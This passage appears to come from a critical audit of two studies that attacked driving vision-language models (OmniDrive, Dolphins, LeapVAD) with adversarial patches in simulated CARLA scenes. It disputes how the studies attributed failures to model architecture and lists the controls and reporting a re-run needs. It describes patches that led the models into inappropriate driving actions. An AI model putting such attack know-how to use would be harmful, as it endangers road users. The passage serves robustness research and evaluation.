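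The April paper also attributes between 76.8% and 81.5% of each model's vulnerability to its vision encoder, but gives no method for calculating these shares. The attacks used only the models' inputs and outputs, which aren't enough to separate the encoder's contribution from that of the language model behind it. That would take another experiment, such as replacing one encoder or feeding the language model a correct description of the attacked scene.

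The March explanations concern the link between vision and language, and they can account for almost any result. When OmniDrive's ASR was similar in both scenes, Fernandez and colleagues suggested that its projection network acts as a bottleneck that limits the attack. When OmniDrive was the weakest model at 10 to 25 metres, they said the same network made it uniformly vulnerable. The bottleneck is also doubtful because OmniDrive passes the features from all its image patches to the language model.

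They also suggest that OmniDrive's failures were shorter because it processes each frame separately, while cross-attention lets Dolphins track time. Ma and colleagues, who built Dolphins, instead enabled it to track time by training it on video and marking the order of the frames. If the Clemson test showed Dolphins one frame at a time, its ability to track time can't explain the difference.

LeapVAD's results are the most likely to reflect an effect of architecture, because it lists critical objects before it decides, which might well help it keep track of a pedestrian. But LeapAD's automatic labelling rules for CARLA covered pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights and stop signs, but not barriers. If LeapVAD trained on similar labels, its training data could explain why it did better at the crosswalk than on the highway.

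Comparing OmniDrive's two versions, Omni-L and Omni-Q, would test the link much better. They use the same image encoder but connect it to the language model differently, and Wang and colleagues trained both on the same driving data. Attacking both with equal effort would come close to varying only that connection, although Omni-Q also learns to detect objects in three dimensions. The Clemson studies tested only Omni-L.

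### What survives the audit

All three models failed often under attack. The lowest ASR in either study's main tables is 58.3%, for a patch made for another model. Without a patch, the rates of inappropriate action in the March study ranged from 3.8% to 6.3%. It is hard to explain a gap this large by any of the problems above.

Converter errors, for instance, would have to be very large to explain this result. LeapVAD's crosswalk ASR in March was 68.4%. If the true rate were only 10%, the converter would have had to misclassify at least 65% of the safe answers as dangerous. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation. Five runs can have a margin of error of 40 points, but even that would leave the rate well above the baseline.

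Without the missing control, we cannot tell whether the adversarial pattern misled the models or any bright poster would have done so. The second possibility would be worse for a carmaker, because the models could then be misled without an attacker. The evidence also covers only two simulated scenes on one map, and Fernandez and colleagues leave tests with real displays to future work.

### What a re-run should report

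If the researchers kept every output, they could supply several of the missing results without running the simulator again. A full re-run should report:

1. **Models.** The exact versions, prompts and image sizes, what replaced any missing cameras or earlier frames, and whether LeapVAD's memory bank was frozen.
2. **Training data.** Which CARLA maps each model trained on, with the test on a map that none of them has seen.
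3. **Action labels.** The full rule for turning text or coordinates into an action, including how it treats "maintain speed", "slow down" and unusable answers.
4. **Converter errors.** True and false positive rates for each model, from hand-labelled outputs with and without the attack.
5. **Controls.** Results with no patch, an ordinary advertisement and the adversarial patch in the same position, as well as scenes with no pedestrian or barrier.
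6. **Attack effort.** Which model each search queried, how many independent patches it produced, and how success rose with the number of queries.
7. **Individual runs.** The number of frames and failures in each run, whether the models saw identical frames, and what every margin of error means.
8. **Comparisons between models.** The paired difference for each pair of models, with its interval, under several prompts and scoring rules.
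9. **Distance and duration.** The number of frames behind each distance, and the longest run of failures as a share of all frames in that run.
10. **Transfer.** The raw ASR for every patch on every model, printed before any ratio, and one denominator used throughout.
11. **Architecture.** Omni-L and Omni-Q attacked separately with equal effort, before anyone credits or blames the link between vision and language.
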